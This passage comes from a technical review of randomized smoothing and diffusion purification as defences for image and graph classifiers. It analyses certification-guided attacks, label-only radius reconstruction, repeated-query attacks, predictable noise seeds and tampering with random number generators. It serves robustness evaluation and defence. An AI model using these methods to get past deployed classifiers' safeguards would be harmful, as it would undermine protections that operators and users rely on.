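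These objections don't apply to all of the evidence. When Cullen and colleagues compared the attacks at equal success rates, theirs still came closer to the certified radius than PGD or Carlini–Wagner. On the MACER-trained model at σ = 0.25, the Certification Aware Attack and PGD both succeeded on every picture, so their medians cover the same pictures, and the Certification Aware Attack had a 19% smaller median. But that model's certified radii were only around 0.03, so the attack can't have gained much from long, well-informed jumps. At the two higher noise levels, PGD came closer to the certified radius, by a factor of almost four at σ = 1.0. Cullen and colleagues think a wider range of settings would have improved these results.

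The experiments show that the Certification Aware Attack often finds smaller perturbations than PGD with a fixed step, and finds them faster, so it is a useful way to test how tight a certificate is. This is a narrower claim than the paper makes, because the experiments don't show that an attacker needs certificates to get these results. The interval-bound experiment comes closest to testing the effect of access to certificates, but PGD still had no search back towards the original input.

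### Attacks on models without certificates

Two papers from early 2023 use certified radii to attack ordinary models that have no certificates to release. In both, the attacker builds a smoothed version of the target and calculates the radii from it.

Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, attacked networks that label every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. The attacker wants to change as many of these labels as possible within a limit on the total perturbation, so it pays to concentrate on pixels that are easy to change. Qu and colleagues add very weak noise (σ = 0.001) to eight copies of the picture, average the network's confidence scores for each pixel, and convert the highest average into a radius. Each pixel's loss then gets the weight

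w = 1/(1 + exp(a · radius + b)), with a = 2 and b = −4,

and ordinary PGD maximises the weighted loss.

The formula is meant to favour pixels with small radii. With the published settings, however, a pixel with an average confidence of 0.999 has a radius of 0.003 and a weight of 0.9819, while one with a radius of zero has a weight of 0.9820. A difference this small would hardly affect the attack. If the radius is measured in multiples of σ instead, the weights are 0.10 and 0.98, which fits the behaviour Qu and colleagues describe. The experiments may therefore have used that scale.

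Across three networks, three datasets and three measures of distance, the weights improved on PGD by an average of 13.9%, measured as the relative fall in pixel accuracy. The attack took 4.0 seconds per picture instead of 3.6. Qu and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see only the network's confidence scores. This attacker estimated gradients from two queries per round and updated the radii every 16 rounds, which raised the average to 2.5 queries per round. The version without radii did less damage, even with extra rounds to equalise the number of queries.

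*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (Wang, Pang and Dong, 2023) did the same with graph neural networks. Its certificate is the number of links an attacker can change without affecting a node's label. The attacker calculates it from 200 randomly altered graphs, or from 20 when poisoning the training data, and gives nodes with small certificates large weights in the attack's loss. The target is again an ordinary network.

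Unlike *Et Tu Certifications*, this study has a control, because Wang and colleagues kept the underlying attack and its budget the same and changed only the weights. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack on Cora, a graph of scientific papers, when the attacker could change a number of links equal to 20% of the total. The first two attacks alter the graph after training, and the other two alter it before training.

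| Weights | CW-PGD | CE-PGD | Minmax | MetaTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 71% | 62% | 68% |
| Random | 77% | 75% | 65% | 72% |
| Number of links | 72% | 70% | 61% | 66% |
| Centrality in the graph | 73% | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Certificate | 70% | 66% | 55% | 62% |

Attacks weighted by certificates did the most damage in every column, and also on two other graphs. Random weights made the attacks less effective, so weighting alone doesn't explain the gain. This is good evidence that certificates help identify which nodes are easy to attack. It doesn't show that they are better than a plain confidence score, because Wang and colleagues did not include weights based on the network's ordinary output. That comparison matters because both kinds of certificate grow with the probability of the top label.

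### Withholding certificates

*Et Tu Certifications* concludes that operators should treat certificates as highly confidential. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because an attacker can calculate it from the label probabilities and σ. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend releasing only labels. In 2025 they proposed trusted access, which would limit certificates to people the operator trusts.

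Withholding certificates would deprive an attacker of useful information if outsiders can only query the system, because a radius gives the attacker a score as well as a label. Radii would also help someone train a surrogate, since Φ(R/σ) measures how strongly the model favours the label. Withholding certificates achieves nothing if outsiders have the weights.

#### Reconstructing a radius from labels

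An attacker who sees only labels can still estimate the distance to the decision boundary by sampling. The attacker adds Gaussian noise to the picture, submits many noisy versions, and counts how often the original label comes back. If the boundary is nearly straight, a share p of original labels puts it about sΦ⁻¹(p) away, where s is the standard deviation of the attacker's noise. With s = 0.5 and 977 original labels out of 1,000, the estimate is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0, give or take about 0.04. This distance isn't guaranteed, but the test with a guessed σ suggests that an estimate may be enough.

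If the operator withholds the radius, the attacker needs about a thousand queries instead of one to find the distance at a point. At 0.15 seconds per call to PREDICT, that takes two and a half minutes per point. This only slows the attacker down unless the operator also limits queries. Nobody in this literature has measured how much a label-only policy reduces the success of such an attack.

Qu and colleagues argue that a defender can't remove the information, because the network would have to give every label the same confidence, which would reduce it to random guessing. This is true for an attacker who has the weights. But an operator can hide the confidence scores from everyone else and still return the best label, with no loss of accuracy.

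#### Secrecy and the need for a radius

Withheld certificates do poorly on Carlini and colleagues' two tests for a legitimate secret. An operator can't replace a leaked radius without changing the model or its noise level, and an attacker can approximate the radius through queries. Withholding it can still make attacks beyond R harder, as limiting queries does.

Hiding certified radii from attackers also hides them from honest users. Someone who receives only a label can't tell whether it holds for changes up to 2.0 or might change at 0.01, and certified models exist to provide that information. Trusted access would let an auditor or a hospital see the radii while anonymous users see only labels. The operator would then have to decide whom to trust, since an approved user could be an attacker or could pass the radii on.

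Evaluators often don't need the radii for individual inputs submitted by the public. In *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers stop using the average radius to compare smoothed models and report the distribution of pA instead. An operator could publish that distribution for a standard set of test pictures. Customers could then see how strong the certificates tend to be, while an attacker with a particular picture would learn very little about that picture.

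A system's behavior can also reveal whether an input was certified. If an operator sends every uncertified input to a human reviewer, the sender can infer the result from the delay. An attacker could use this yes-or-no signal even if the interface never returns a radius.

#### Faster radii

The computation needed for certification has so far limited how often operators and attackers can request a radius. Park and colleagues built RRISE, an estimator that replaces 10,000 noisy evaluations with a single pass through a second network. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling on four image datasets, although both methods ran at a confidence level of only 75%. Other methods stop sampling once the answer is clear, but the two that Park and colleagues tested still needed about 5,900 and 7,300 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10.

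An attacker with the weights could train such an estimator and use it to choose steps. Preparing the training data takes many noisy evaluations of the base classifier, and RRISE makes up for that computation only after about 50,000 to 100,000 certificates. An attacker who needs 50 certificates per picture would have to attack at least 1,000 pictures before the estimator saved any time. RRISE also calibrates its radii on ordinary pictures, and Park and colleagues warn that the guarantee assumes later inputs come from the same distribution. Adversarial pictures generally don't, so the attacker would have to check the final picture with a real vote.

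RRISE is more useful to operators, but publishing its results is also riskier. Its estimator is fast enough to return a radius with every prediction. Because each radius comes from a single pass through a fixed network, it has no sampling noise, and anyone who sends two queries can see small differences that 1,000 noisy copies would hide. The calibration also does not guarantee protection against an attacker who searches for inputs on which the estimator is too confident, and such a search could produce a radius larger than the theorem supports.

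Deciding whether to give an attacker certificates is simpler for researchers testing a certified model than for its operator. A white-box attacker should have them by default, because the attacker can compute them from the weights. In a label-only test, the attacker should see a radius only if the real system returns one, and the researcher should then describe the access as score-based instead of label-only.

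## The number of Monte Carlo samples

PREDICT and CERTIFY use Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates probabilities from random draws, so their results depend on n, the number of noisy copies the defender draws. Researchers who let an attacker "control the number of samples" may mean that the attacker chooses how many samples to use in the attacker's own calculations, knows the defender's n, or can change the defender's n.

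An attacker with ordinary white-box access can know the sample count n that the deployed system uses and can choose the attack sample count m on a private copy. But changing n on the deployed system requires write access to the operator's software.

An attacker with write access to the number of samples, n, could stop the classifier from giving answers. With α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains on every picture if it draws only ten copies, because a fair coin lands the same way ten times in a row about twice in a thousand attempts, which is more often than α allows. CERTIFY cannot return a radius with nine copies, and with ten its largest radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.0015. The smaller radii would still be valid, as long as the code used the new n in its calculations.

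Outsiders can sometimes influence n without write access. Park and colleagues describe certification methods that draw fewer copies for easy pictures and more for ambiguous ones. Anyone who submits pictures with a nearly tied vote can make such a system draw almost the maximum number of copies each time. This wastes the operator's computing time but doesn't make a certificate false.

### Sample size and the certified radius

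Suppose all n copies vote for the same label. If that label's true probability were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which pⁿ equals the error rate α, so it is α^(1/n). For 100 copies and α = 0.001 the bound is 0.933, and no picture can get a higher one. At σ = 0.5, this limits the radius as follows:

| Copies n | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 90% of votes agree |
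|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

With exact probabilities, the radius in the last column would be 0.64, so drawing more than 1,000 copies adds little to the radius for such a picture. When the vote is unanimous, the radius keeps growing with more copies, but ever more slowly. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million unanimous votes, or more than seven hours per ImageNet picture at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported.

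Published values of n range from 100 to 100,000, according to *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022). Small values are still in use. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a smoothed detector of fake speech with 100 copies.

### Wrong answers inside the radius

Maho and colleagues also stress that a certificate covers only the ideal smoothed classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same picture. The finite-sample classifier draws new noise on each call, so its answer can vary when the vote is close.

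Take a picture with a top-label probability of 0.90 at σ = 0.5, and so a radius of 0.64. In the worst case that the theorem allows, an attacker who moves it 0.615 reduces the right label's probability to 0.52 and gives one wrong label the other 0.48. The ideal classifier still returns the right label, as the certificate promises. A model that takes a plain majority vote, without abstaining, will sometimes return the wrong one:

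| Copies n | Wrong on a single call | Wrong at least once in five calls | How often PREDICT would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 34% | 88% | over 99% |
| 1,001 | 10% | 42% | 98% |
| 10,001 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 24% |

The attacker in the third column submits the same picture five times and needs no gradients, no certificates and no further search.

PREDICT abstains unless the top label leads the runner-up by a margin that two equally likely labels would produce with probability at most α. A less likely label reaches that margin even less often, so PREDICT returns the wrong label with probability at most α per call. With about 100 copies, it would do so in this example roughly once in 10,000 calls.

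The limit applies to each call separately. Over 1,000 calls at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong answer could in principle reach 63%, and in this example it would be a little under 10%. An operator who expects repeated attempts can choose a smaller α. With 100 copies and two labels, lowering α from 0.001 to one in a million raises the number of votes needed to win from 67 to 75, which has little effect on pictures with a clear majority. The same reasoning applies to CERTIFY, since each new run has a chance of up to α of returning a false certificate.

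### Label-only attacks on small samples

When answers vary from call to call, a picture can fool the model on one call and fail on the next. Maho and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example of level Pa as a picture xₐ for which

P( gₙ(xₐ) ≠ g(x₀) ) ≥ Pa,

where x₀ is the original picture, g is the ideal smoothed classifier and gₙ is the finite-sample one. At a level of 0.5, the nearest adversarial example lies on the ideal classifier's boundary. A higher level requires a slightly longer perturbation. To be wrong on 80% of calls with 101 copies, a picture has to give the wrong label a probability of about 0.54, which puts it at least 0.1σ past the boundary. With 10,001 copies, 0.01σ can be enough.

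They tested three label-only attacks, HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS, on 200 ImageNet pictures, with up to 2,000 queries per picture. The base classifier was a standard ResNet-50. Smoothing it with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.15 lowered accuracy by 3% and 12%, respectively. They also smoothed a version retrained on noisy pictures, with σ = 0.25, and varied the sample count n.

All three attacks ended with longer perturbations when the smoothed classifiers used fewer copies, so by this measure the classifiers were more robust. But fewer copies weaken the certificates. At σ = 0.15, reducing n from 100,000 to 100 lowers the largest radius that can be certified from 0.57 to 0.23.

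The attacks are vulnerable to wrong answers because they all use binary search to find the boundary between the original picture and one that the model labels differently. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and it can't recover. If the boundary is nearly straight, the error rate exceeds 10% within 0.16σ of it when n is 100, and within 0.016σ when n is 10,000. The search line often crosses the boundary at a shallow angle, so the unreliable stretch along the line can be much longer than these distances.

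HopSkipJump's next step adds to the problem. It estimates a gradient by sending noisy versions of the point it has found and checking which of them change the label. If the point isn't on the boundary, all the versions may get the same label, which sometimes made the attack crash. SurFree doesn't estimate a gradient, but it relies on the boundary being smooth. RayS uses binary search only to shorten its perturbations, so small samples affected it less.

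To save queries, Maho and colleagues accepted a picture as having level Pa once the classifier mislabeled a share Pa of its noisy copies. This makes the perturbations slightly too long. At a level of 0.8, the picture is at least 0.84σ past the boundary, although 0.1σ could be enough with 101 copies. This probably matters little, since the perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

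Raising the noise level σ didn't help either, since it lowered accuracy without making the attacks noticeably harder. Against RayS, the noise-trained classifier did worse than the original network without smoothing. Maho and colleagues conclude that a good defence against label-only attacks needs a small σ and few copies, while large certificates need the opposite.

### Whether the protection is real

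Part of the protection that Maho and colleagues measured is real, because smoothing can move the boundary away from a picture. In one case, they drew a line from a picture through an adversarial example on the unsmoothed network's boundary. The smoothed classifier's boundary was a distance of about 4 further along that line. That shift depends on σ and would be the same for any number of copies.

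The extra protection from a small n is different because it comes only from noise in the attacker's view of the ideal boundary, which doesn't move when n changes. An attacker can reduce this noise by sending each test picture several times and taking the most common answer. In the example with a wrong-label probability of 0.48 and 101 copies, a single call misleads the attacker 34% of the time. Taking the majority of 101 calls reduces this to about one time in 2,000.

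However, repeating every step of a 2,000-query attack 101 times would take about 200,000 queries, or more than eight hours per picture at 0.15 seconds per query. A sensible attacker would repeat only the tests near the boundary, where answers disagree. An operator with strict query limits could still get some practical benefit from a small n.

Maho and colleagues describe no attack that repeats its tests, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain against one. The nearest evidence comes from other randomized defences. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker who repeated test inputs and discarded those with inconsistent answers scored 16.7% higher than one who ignored the randomness. *ADS-C* (2026) states that repetition can undo any defence that adds fresh randomness to each query. For a smoothed classifier, repetition recovers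 the ideal classifier's answer, which may still be correct.

Attackers with the weights don't have this problem, because they can compute gradients on a private copy with any m. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) ran a PGD attack on two versions of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, the usual one, which draws new noise for each call, and one that reuses the same noise. With about five or more noisy copies, the two were equally robust. They conclude that the protection comes from combining predictions for nearby images, and that unpredictable noise adds nothing.

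Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, give a simple model in which voting removes a defence's apparent benefit. Each input is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve around −1 or +1, depending on its class, and the classifier returns the sign. Suppose an attacker can move an input by 0.5. The percentages below follow from their formulas:

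| Defence | Correct without attack | Still correct under attack | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise with σ = 1, one vote | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| The same noise, a very large number of votes | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Noise reduced the share of all inputs that the classifier got right under attack. A single noisy vote looks better than no defence in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, only because noise reduced accuracy without an attack even more. Their model doesn't show that smoothing is useless, because its classifier has a straight boundary, which smoothing leaves in place. Smoothing can move a neural network's curved boundary.

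### Resubmitting the same picture

An attacker who needs only one success, such as one spam message getting through, can submit the same input until the model makes a mistake. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the model labels an input correctly with probability p on each call, it gets N calls in a row right with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.99, it gets 100 calls in a row right only 37% of the time.

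To measure the effect, they ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the base classifier, divided the results into groups of n, and took a majority vote in each group. From these votes they calculated the chance of an error per call. For every n they tried, including the usual 100, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. A classifier that reused the same noise gave the same answer every time, so repeated attempts did not lower its accuracy.

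These votes didn't include PREDICT's option to abstain, which would have limited the chance of an error to α per call. Fixed noise is at least as good only on average, not for each picture, as Lucas and colleagues state. If a picture has a 34% chance of an error per call, fixing the noise creates a 34% chance of getting it wrong on every call. Fixing the noise also gives up the certificate, as they acknowledge.

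*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) offers some theoretical support for randomness. It treats attack and defence as a game and shows that no deterministic classifier is the most robust against every possible attack. But an advantage that holds on average over the random draws applies to an attacker with one attempt. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one draw that makes the classifier fail, so the threat model should include the number of permitted attempts.

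If the system stored its first answer to each picture, an attacker could not get a new answer by submitting the same picture again. The attacker could still make the system draw new noise by changing one pixel value by a single step, which would hardly affect the vote.

### One evaluation or many

Researchers who test diffusion-based purification disagree about the same issue. A purifier adds noise to an input image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, does this once and classifies the result, so it is like a smoothed classifier with n = 1 and no certificate.

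DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was 70.64%, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reduced this to 46.84% by running PGD with better gradients, averaged over 20 random draws per step. The 46.84% is the mean of five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.44 points. Repeating the experiment makes the average more reliable, but doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed with several attempts at the same picture.

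A single purification gives little information about a picture because the result is so random. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that the random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified pictures as small changes to the input did.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) purified each attacked picture ten times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any of the ten wrong. With DiffPure, the classifier got 46.3% of pictures wrong on some attempts but not on others. Wang, Fu and colleagues also prove that testing each picture fewer times than the attacker may submit it tends to overestimate robustness. Suppose a picture survives 70% of purifications. One test gives an expected score of 70%, but the picture survives all ten attempts only 2.8% of the time.

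Worst-of-ten scoring also counts errors that the attack didn't cause. On unmodified pictures, DiffPure was right 90.98% of the time on average, but it was right all ten times on only 76.56% of them. When DiffHammer could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the worst-of-ten score was 35.16%. Reporting only that figure would hide the fact that almost a quarter of the pictures had failed without any attack.

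Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that the defender should purify several copies and take a majority vote. They attacked 256 CIFAR-10 pictures using gradients that they had corrected for errors in earlier software. GDMP is a purifier that also steers its result towards the original input. The table gives accuracy under attack:

| Purified copies | DiffPure, every copy correct | DiffPure, majority correct | GDMP, every copy correct | GDMP, majority correct |
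|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.6% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 32.8% |

More votes helped here, whereas fewer votes had helped in the tests by Maho and colleagues, but the attackers differed. Kassis and colleagues had accurate gradients, so noisy answers didn't disrupt their search, and voting prevented errors on pictures that failed in fewer than half of the purifications. Majority voting did better even though the attack on 128 copies had better gradients, averaged over 128 draws instead of 10.

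The size of that improvement is less certain. Kassis and colleagues tested the picture at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first success. A single purification can easily fail by chance at one of those steps, but a vote over 128 copies rarely does, so part of the gain may come from the stopping rule. A researcher can check this by scoring the final picture again with new noise. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) did so with 32 new draws for three purifiers of the web pages that AI agents read, and the accuracies changed by at most 2.6 points.

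Voting doesn't protect these purifiers from every attack. Kassis and colleagues also tested an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visible difference instead of a fixed distance. Against a vote over 128 copies, the attack left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under the same kind of attack, but much better results for its own purifier.

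Better gradients also account for much of the fall in DiffPure's scores. With one purification per picture, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% on the smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks, compared with the original 70.64%. The figure fell to 30.86% when they purified the final picture 20 times and counted a single misclassification as a failure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had used the same 20-fold test with less accurate gradients and obtained 56.25%, so repeated evaluation didn't make up for the weaker attack.

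Researchers still haven't agreed on one procedure. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs, and *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's approach. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on 64 pictures gave an average accuracy of 28.1% (18 pictures) over its last 50 steps, a minimum of 21.9% (14 pictures) and a worst-case estimate of 14.1% (9 pictures), so the choice of score alone halved the apparent robustness.

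It would be more useful to estimate each final picture's failure rate from many new draws and publish those rates. Readers could then calculate the score for whichever attacker they choose. For example, a picture that fails in 30% of purifications would rarely survive ten attempts, but a majority vote over 101 copies would almost never misclassify it.

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated evaluation in *PurSAMERE* by building a deterministic purifier. The method still needs random noise for its calculations, but it uses the same noise every time, so one evaluation per picture is enough. They assume the attacker knows this noise.

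## Knowing or influencing the random draws and the noise level

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a given input, CERTIFY issues a false certificate with probability at most α. The input must therefore be chosen before the noise is drawn, or at least without knowledge of the draws. If an attacker sees the noise first and picks an image to suit it, the votes are no longer a fair sample and α no longer limits the error.

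CERTIFY's separate second sample prevents a milder form of this bias in choosing the label, but it doesn't help if the attacker knows that sample too.

### Reused draws

Suppose the operator generates n noise images ε₁, …, εₙ once and adds the same ones to every picture. The share of votes for label c then depends only on the picture:

p̂(x) = (number of draws i for which f(x + εᵢ) = c) / n.

An attacker who has the weights and the noise can calculate this share offline, and can estimate the true pA by running their own copy of the model on new noise. They then search for an image whose vote share exceeds the true pA by so much that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound exceeds it too.

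An attacker can find a false certificate by trying many pictures blindly. At α = 0.001, 5,000 pictures yield up to about five false certificates on average. If the tries are roughly independent and the error rate is actually 0.001, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Pictures that differ by only a few pixel values get nearly the same votes from the same noise, so the attacker has to try pictures that differ more.

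Fresh draws also produce up to five false certificates in 5,000 runs, but these are much less useful to an attacker. The attacker would have to do the runs on the operator's system, which would take about 21 hours at 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, and running a falsely certified picture again would probably correct the mistake. With reused noise, the attacker can search on their own computer and submit one picture, which gets a false certificate every time.

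Optimisation can do better than blind trial and error, especially against small samples. The average of 100 CIFAR-10 noise images typically lies within about 0.1σ of zero along a direction chosen before they are drawn. But that average is itself an image about 5.5σ long, so the noise is off-centre by 5.5σ along the average's own direction. If an attacker found a picture on the decision boundary where the network reacts mainly to that direction, all 100 noisy copies would probably get the same label, and at σ = 0.5 CERTIFY would return a radius of 0.75 when the true radius is zero. With 100,000 noise images the offset is only 0.18σ, so 57% of the copies would get that label and the radius would be about 0.08. These figures are only a rough guide, because an attacker can't freely choose the direction a real network reacts to.

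Lucas and colleagues found that a classifier that reused noise was as robust to a PGD attack as one that drew fresh noise. However, they measured the accuracy of a plain vote, which can be hard to overturn and still be useless for estimating pA.

### The seed as a secret key

Most programs calculate their noise with a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Two copies of a generator with the same seed produce the same sequence (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023, *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*). Under Kerckhoffs's principle, we assume the attacker knows the generator, but the seed could still serve as a secret key.

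The seed's great advantage as a key is that it is easy to replace. An operator can use a new one for every query without affecting the model's accuracy.

The main reason to fix the seed is to make results easier to check. Dahiya and colleagues note that a hardware generator makes it difficult to repeat a program's run and see whether it behaved as expected. An auditor who wants to confirm that a picture received 90,300 votes out of 100,000 needs the same noise to reproduce the count. A fixed seed also lets an operator generate the noise images once and cache them, and the same picture always gets the same answer.

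But a fixed seed is hard to keep secret. Programmers often choose familiar numbers such as 0 or 42, and someone with the weights can test a guess by running CERTIFY and comparing the radius with the operator's. The generator may also protect the seed poorly. Dahiya and colleagues say that the designers of Philox, the generator in the machine-learning library PyTorch, deliberately weakened its cipher to make it faster.

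An operator can make audits reproducible without a fixed seed by generating the seed after the picture arrives and storing it with the certificate. An auditor can then repeat the run, while an attacker learns the seed too late to choose a picture for it. To allow caching, the operator can calculate the seed from the picture and a secret key. If the seed depended on the picture alone, every small change to the picture would produce new noise that an attacker could predict, so 5,000 small changes would give the attacker 5,000 independent tries.

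An auditor should choose the seed for an official test, because a company that wants impressive certificates could otherwise try 1,000 seeds on a picture and publish the best result.

Some certification methods use an additional random number that needs the same protection. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) improves the Clopper–Pearson bound with a number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After n unanimous votes, the bound on pA becomes (α/W)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). With 100 votes and α = 0.001, this is 0.933 when W is 1 and 0.977 when W is 0.01. As W falls towards α, the bound approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit. The overall error rate stays at α if W is drawn fairly, but an attacker who could predict W would wait to submit a picture until a small value was due.

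A white-box attacker should be given a reused seed, since it is a setting like any other. The only random draws such an attacker doesn't know are fresh ones made after the picture arrives. An attacker who chooses the operator's seed, rather than just knowing it, is tampering.

### Attacks on the random number generator

An attacker who can change the generator doesn't need to predict the random draws. Dahiya and colleagues give their attacker only this access. The attacker may want to enlarge the certified radii, so the user trusts fragile predictions, or to shrink them, so the user wastes computing time or gets no answer. One of their examples is a military analyst who uses smoothing to check whether a satellite image shows an enemy tank.

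Their experiments used 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, a noise level of 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. In the simplest attack, the attacker replaces the Gaussian noise with noise from another distribution, while CERTIFY goes on using the Gaussian formula. Dahiya and colleagues tried four replacements:

- Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails
- half-normal noise, which is Gaussian noise with every minus sign removed
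- uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25
- Bernoulli noise, where each value is either 0 or 1.

Half-normal noise made the radius more than 1.5 times too large on 28% of the pictures that kept their original label, and uniform noise did so on 35%. This is partly because their standard deviations are about 0.15 and 0.14, while the formula assumes 0.25, so these attacks partly amount to misreporting σ. Laplace and Bernoulli noise reduced the radius on most pictures.

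An operator could notice these replacements from the model's accuracy. With its original noise, the classifier got 374 of the 500 pictures right, compared with 314 under half-normal noise, 297 under Laplace noise and 140 under uniform noise. Even the first two drops, of 12 to 15 percentage points, would be easy to notice on a standard test set, although Dahiya and colleagues call them "nominal".

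#### Changing single bits

The second attack is harder to spot. Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, and NumPy turns each into a Gaussian number by dividing the area under the bell curve into layers. Eight bits choose the layer, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the layer.

The attacker can change any of these parts. Turning some negative signs positive makes the noise lopsided and alters only one bit in 64. Halving some of the layer numbers pulls the noise towards zero. Altering the position bits pushes the noise outwards, but even the strongest version made the radius more than 1.5 times too large on only 4% of pictures. The table shows the strongest and mildest versions of the other two attacks. Its last column gives the p-value from the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks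 whether 5,000 numbers could plausibly come from a bell curve. A value below 0.01 counts as a failure, and unaltered noise had a p-value of 0.203.

| Attack | Pictures with a radius over 1.5 times too large | Largest increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, strongest | 28% | 81-fold | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Signs, mildest | 9% | 18-fold | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Layers, strongest | 26% | 41-fold | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
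| Layers, mildest | 7% | 6-fold | 0.045 |

The abstract describes an attack that misstates robustness by up to 81 times and is hard to detect, but these two properties apply to different settings. The 81-fold increase comes from the strongest sign attack, which the Shapiro–Wilk test detects easily. That figure also depends on a tiny radius without the attack, which must have been below 0.01 because CERTIFY can't return a radius above about 0.80 with these settings.

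The mildest layer attack passed the Shapiro–Wilk test but still inflated 7% of the radii by a factor of more than 1.5. Dahiya and colleagues didn't search for adversarial examples inside these inflated radii. They estimate the danger from the rates at which Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples at 1.5 and 2 times the correctly certified radius.

#### Detection and remedies

NIST publishes 15 tests for generators used in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues found that three of them (frequency, cumulative sums and runs) detected every altered generator on streams of a million bits. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for those three tests, but the mildest attacks became detectable only above about 100,000 bits. Their claim that the NIST tests miss the attack therefore holds for short streams. A failed test doesn't prove tampering, since the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator,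 failed nearly all of the tests.

An operator has far more noise to examine than these tests use. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies takes about 31 million noise values. The average of that many unaltered values should lie within about 0.0005σ of zero, so checking the average would expose the sign attack even if it changed only one value in a thousand. The harder problem is that a compromised machine could send unaltered values to the test and altered ones to the classifier.

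Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several tests for Gaussian noise on about 100,000 samples from the distribution the application uses. They found that no single test caught every attack reliably, and that the unaltered PCG64 generator failed one of the tests at this sample size. They also want outside experts to inspect generators, and designers to treat the code that shapes the noise as security-critical. A cryptographic generator isn't enough, because an attacker can alter its output when the software converts it to Gaussian noise. Constant checking would be slow, since the NIST suite takes hours to run, so they suggest separate tests for approving a system and for detecting attacks while it runs.

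Both kinds of attack require write access to something the defence depends on, but they do not require the weights or gradients. To replace the distribution, the attacker must change the sampling code or run the service that does the sampling. A cloud provider might remove a customer's noise with a diffusion model and add its own. To change single bits, the attacker must alter the generator's source code or flip bits in the hardware.

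Such access is rare but has a precedent. The US National Security Agency pushed for Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator with a backdoor, to become a standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. Dahiya and colleagues are right to include such attackers in a threat model for the whole system. But these attacks tamper with the defence, so a white-box test of a smoothed classifier should assume that the generator works as designed.

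### Noise levels that depend on the input

Changing the noise level σ on the operator's server is also tampering. But if the operator's software chooses σ separately for each picture, anyone who submits a picture influences σ without tampering.

Designers have good reason to vary σ, because the best compromise between accuracy and large radii differs between pictures. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) choose for each picture the σ that gives the largest radius under the two-sided formula for R, accounting for how pA and pB change with σ. They start from the noise level used in training and adjust it by gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining.

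The standard theorem alone doesn't justify these radii, because a perturbed image may get a different σ and so be classified by a different smoothed classifier.

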